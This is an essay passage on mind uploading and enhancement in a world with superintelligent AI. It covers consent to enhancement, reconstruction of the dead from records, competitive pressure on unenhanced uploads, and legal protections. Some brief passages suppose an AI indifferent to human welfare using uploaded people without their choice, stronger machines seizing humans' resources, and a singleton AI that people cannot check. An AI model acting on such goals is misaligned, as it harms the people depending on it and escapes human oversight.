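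Enhanced uploads might even be cheaper to run than faithful ones. A faithful upload is inefficient because the computer uses most of its processing power to imitate cells. Similarly, a modern computer can run a forty-year-old game by imitating the old machine's circuits, but a version rewritten for the new machine needs far less power. If uploads paid for their own processing, Ruth might pay more to stay as she was than to be redesigned to think more clearly. People on small incomes would then have a financial reason to accept changes they didn't otherwise want.

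A law could remove that reason by guaranteeing everyone enough processing for a faithful upload. Another could require every new upload to wake up unenhanced and wait a year before choosing whether to be enhanced. If one AI ran all the computers that could hold an upload, such rules would be easier to enforce than Salamon's limits on rival laboratories. But the AI would enforce them only if doing so fit its goals. An AI whose goals did not include people's welfare might upload nobody, or might upload people for other purposes and give them no choice about enhancement.

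The year's wait would let people give better-informed consent to enhancement. Someone who agrees before the operation to wake up enhanced can't know whether she would have been happy as an unenhanced upload. If she wakes up unchanged, she can find out, and she can talk to people who enhanced themselves earlier and to others who decided against it.

### People rebuilt from preserved brains and records

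Many of the people an AI might upload will have died before it existed. Chalmers considers two ways to bring them back. If someone preserved a person's brain at a low temperature, an AI might restart it or make an upload from it. Otherwise, the AI could try reconstructive uploading, his term for building an upload from sources such as brain scans, medical data, genes, videos, letters and the memories of people who knew the person. He thinks a superintelligent AI might be able to reconstruct much of a person from these sources, because human brains share so much structure.

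Some people are already preparing for the first method. Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* describes how the startup Nectome fixes brain tissue with chemicals and then cools it. In 2015 researchers reported that this technique had preserved the fine structure of rabbit and pig brains. The preserved brain no longer works and cannot be restarted, so the person could return only through uploading. MIT Technology Review reported in 2018 that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had joined Nectome's waiting list.

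Reconstruction from records would leave far more for the AI to fill in. A woman who speaks 16,000 words a day for 80 years says about 470 million words, and a transcript would take up about 3 gigabytes. The Oxford roadmap's model of a brain at the level of spikes and synapses needs 8,000 terabytes, nearly three million times as much. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since much of a brain is presumably the same in everyone and much of the rest may not matter. But an enormous number of different minds would still be consistent with the same transcript.

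An AI reconstructing a dead woman's mind from records has to pick one of the minds that fit the records. If they don't mention how she felt about her brother, the AI can leave her with no feelings about him or give her the most likely ones. It could also use her brother's diary, in which case she may remember a childhood holiday better than she did when she was alive. Each choice affects who wakes up, and none simply copies her original mind.

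The available records would also bias the result. People film birthdays and weddings more often than sleepless nights, so an AI that relied on family videos might produce a more cheerful woman than the one who died. She would sincerely say that she had always been like this, and her friends might be delighted if they had also forgotten her bad years.

A preserved brain raises the same problem when illness has damaged it. If a mathematician died with advanced Alzheimer's disease, hardly anyone would want the AI to reproduce his final state. If it instead restored the abilities he had at fifty, he would be radically enhanced compared with the man who died, but most people would call this a cure. His papers from that time might show how well he could reason but not which mistakes he habitually made in private. If the AI left those mistakes out, it would make him a slightly better mathematician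 than he ever was, without anyone having decided to enhance him.

The AI could test its work by holding back some of the records, such as a tenth of the woman's letters, and checking whether the reconstructed woman would have written them. This would catch a bad imitation, but it can't check memories that nobody recorded. For those, she would be much like the language model trained on a diary, which invents a childhood when asked about one. An honest AI could at least mark which of her memories came from evidence and which were guesses, though she might find it very strange to look up whether she had really loved her father.

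Chalmers says that someone who has their brain preserved should think about what instructions to leave, though he doesn't discuss this blurring of repair and redesign. They could ask to wake up with their faults, or ask the AI to remove a few. He is less sure how to ensure that anyone reconstructs them. A bank account might pay for it, but money may no longer matter after an intelligence explosion. His own plan is to write about uploading, in the hope that someone will reconstruct him to prove him wrong.

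### Staying the same, improving slowly or improving at once

Once superintelligent AI exists, most of the practical reasons for enhancing an upload disappear. If Ruth wants to become a better scientist to cure malaria, an AI will already have cured it or will do so long before she finishes her training. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would do with their lives in such a world. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which machines take over paid work, from deep redundancy, in which most other efforts become pointless too. Nobody needs to exercise if a drug keeps everyone fit, or to practise the violin if an AI can install the skill, and parents might wonder whether a robot would bring up their child better.

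Bostrom answers that a good deal of value would remain. People would still have pleasure, rich experiences and activities worth doing for their own sake. They could take on artificial purposes, like a climber who climbs a mountain even though a helicopter could take her to the summit. They would also have traditions and ties to other people, which can require them to do things themselves. For example, if Ruth promised her grandmother that she would learn the violin by practising, a machine could not keep that promise for her.

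Most of these goods are available to an unenhanced upload, so it would be reasonable for her to stay as she is. However, she could not do so indefinitely if minds grow inflexible with age, as Hanson expects. To stay curious and able to learn for thousands of years, she would eventually need repairs that no human brain has had, which would be a mild enhancement. Otherwise, she would have to restart from an old saved state and lose centuries of memories.

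Improving slowly would suit someone who wants to become more intelligent and remember the process. Yudkowsky proposed in *31 Laws of Fun*, part of a 2008–2009 essay series on what would make a good future enjoyable, that people should get smarter fast enough to make sense of their old experiences but slowly enough to get used to their new intelligence. In his view, smarter people get bored sooner but can also take on challenges they could not have understood before. Someone who became superintelligent overnight would miss the challenges in between.

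Even slow growth doesn't take very long compared with an upload's lifespan. As a rough illustration, suppose one number could measure her mental capacity and it grew by the same percentage every subjective year.

| Growth per subjective year | Subjective time to a millionfold increase | Calendar time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,388 years | 17 months |
| 3% | 467 years | Under 6 months |
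| 10% | 145 years | 53 days |
| 100% | 20 years | About a week |

An uploaded person whose abilities grew by 3% per subjective year would hardly notice the change from one year to the next. But if she ran much faster than a human, friends running at ordinary human speed would still be unable to keep up with her within six months of their own time.

Someone who uploads her mind gains little by enhancing it immediately if she expects to live for a million years. The benefits of a superintelligent life would start sooner, but a century's wait is only a ten-thousandth of that time. Waiting also leaves both choices available. If she enhances herself immediately and it turns out to be a mistake, an AI could restart her from a saved state, but her enhanced self may by then have no wish to go back. A better reason to hurry is that she might be unable to judge a superintelligent life until she has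 one. In that case, thinking it over wouldn't help, although she could still learn something by taking a few small steps first.

A story in *Deep Utopia* shows why "better for her" is hard to assess here. A rich man leaves his fortune to his space heater, and the trustees decide that the best way to help it is to give it a mind. The mind may have a splendid life, but it is hard to see how the heater benefits. Ruth is in a much better position because she has wishes of her own. The more of these her enhancement preserves, the more clearly she is the one who benefits.

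The offer of enhancement also affects people who refuse it. Each partner in a couple content as ordinary uploads may start to wonder every night whether the other will choose to enhance the next day. In the same series of essays, Yudkowsky argues that giving people more options doesn't always help them. He also thinks it would be dispiriting to live alongside vastly superior beings who matter more to the story of the world than you do. He would prefer that the first superintelligence not be a person and act more like a set of background rules, so that people could grow at their own pace without being minor characters. This wouldn't work if some of Ruth's neighbours enhanced themselves right away.

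### Competition against people who decline

Competition could take away uploaded people's freedom to choose whether to be enhanced. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes a scenario in which people upload and make many copies of themselves. Progress in neuroscience then makes it possible to separate the parts of an uploaded mind and connect them to parts of other minds. Parts that follow a common standard earn more because they work together more easily. Eventually there may be no work for which a whole human-like mind is the best tool. The economy would contain structures more intelligent than anything alive today, but perhaps nobody whose welfare mattered.

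In a second scenario, whole minds survive but stop enjoying themselves. Bostrom points out that humour, art and dancing may have helped our ancestors partly by showing off their health and skill. An uploaded worker who can let an employer inspect her code doesn't need to demonstrate her abilities this way. Minds that spend no time on such pleasures would slowly outcompete those that do.

Even a small disadvantage can leave a group with almost none of the wealth if it lasts long enough. Two groups of uploads might start with equal wealth. One invests everything it can, while the other spends enough on music and friendship that its wealth falls by 1% a year relative to the first group's. After a century the second group owns 27% of their combined wealth, and after a thousand years it owns 0.004%.

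Bostrom's scenarios, like Hanson's, start with uploads who work for a living. If superintelligent AI comes first, employers would not press Ruth to enhance, because they would have no use for her at human ability or slightly above it. She would have to live on property, charity or public support. The pressure would come instead from anyone who wanted the energy and computers that kept her running.

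### Could property or law protect them?

Ruth's share of the world's wealth could shrink without harming her. If the economy grows a thousandfold and her wealth only doubles, she is poorer relative to others but can buy twice as much. She could remain an unenhanced upload as long as her income covered the cost of running her.

Whether she could keep running would depend heavily on what she owns, though. Suppose her savings bring in $20,000 a year and she costs $10,000 a year to run. If vast numbers of AI systems compete for a limited supply of energy, its price may rise until she costs $30,000 a year and can no longer afford to keep running. If she owned a computer and a solar farm outright, the same rise in price would make her richer, though it would also tempt her to sell. A government that wanted to protect unenhanced people would therefore do better to give each of them a permanent right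 to some amount of energy than to give them money.

Such a right protects people only if much stronger beings respect it. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson argues that people should care less about whether future robots share human values and more about whether they obey the same laws as humans. The robots would need property and contracts to deal with one another, and robbing retired humans might endanger that system. Pensioners today can likewise live safely among younger and stronger people who don't particularly care about them.

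The comparison is weaker than it looks because younger people expect to grow old and need pensions, while no superintelligence expects to become an ordinary upload. Governments have also protected their own citizens' property for centuries while seizing other people's land, without undermining the citizens' contracts. Hanson's argument works best if taking from humans would be hard to distinguish from taking from weaker AIs, who might then fear losing their own property. A constitution could make the two hard to distinguish, perhaps by placing all property in the same registry and under the same courts.

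Bostrom thinks that in some conditions only worldwide coordination would be enough. He suggests a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, such as a world government or an AI. It would change what success depends on, for example by taxing minds that do nothing but grow and supporting those with lives worth living. It would have to begin before anyone became too powerful to tax.

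A superintelligent AI that existed before uploading could become such an authority without having to defeat competing uploads. Under it, Ruth could stay as she was or improve by 1% a year without losing her place. But she would depend completely on one agency and could not follow its reasoning well enough to check it. If there were several rival AIs, she would not depend on a single one, but they might restart the competition from which she needed protection.

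### Uploading as a way to keep up with AI

Some people hope to avoid this dependence by uploading themselves, which Chalmers thinks would probably be necessary to match the machines. Some AI company leaders have had a similar hope for merging with machines. Altman called a merger "probably our best-case scenario" in a 2017 essay, and Elon Musk has promoted Neuralink's brain implants as a way for humans to keep pace with AI.

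If superintelligent AI arrives first, people could not use uploading to prepare for it. They would need help from the machines they wanted to keep up with. Schons writes in his Asimov Press essay that he began studying brain emulation mainly to make AI safer, by giving AI models some of people's ways of thinking and values. He is now less certain about this because AI is developing so fast.

Even if uploading were available tomorrow, a faithful upload would have trouble keeping up with a superintelligent AI. She could run much faster than a human, but the AI could use the same processors without devoting any of them to simulating ion channels. Both could make a thousand copies of themselves. Uploading would remove the disadvantages of a biological brain but give her no advantage over a mind designed for computers.

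Chess gives some idea of how much speed could compensate for a difference in quality. The best programs are rated roughly 800 points above the best human, although the two scales aren't strictly comparable. If each doubling of a grandmaster's thinking time were worth 50 points, she would need 16 doublings to catch up, or about 65,000 times as long. A move that normally took her three minutes would take four and a half months. An upload of her running 65,000 times faster could do the same thinking in three minutes. But extra time would probably stop improving her play long before the sixteenth doubling, and the program could also use a faster computer.

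An upload might manage the more modest aim of following what AI systems were doing. An ordinary person could wake from eight hours of sleep to find that fast machines had settled something important. In that time, an upload running at 1,000 times human speed would have had nearly a year to read the machines' public proposals, question them and ask other uploads for advice. She would still rely on the machines to explain the hardest parts, but she could check many of the simpler claims herself. This would be useful to a voter or an inspector, and it doesn't require redesigning her mind.

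An uploaded person would have to be enhanced as fast as the AI systems improve to compete with them as an equal. If their capacity doubled every year while hers grew by 3%, the ratio of their capacity to hers would increase about 760-fold in ten years. Running her faster would help only if the AI systems could not speed up as well. Anyone who wants to grow as gradually as Yudkowsky recommends would therefore have to stop trying to keep up, unless AI had already reached its limits or somebody could pause its progress.
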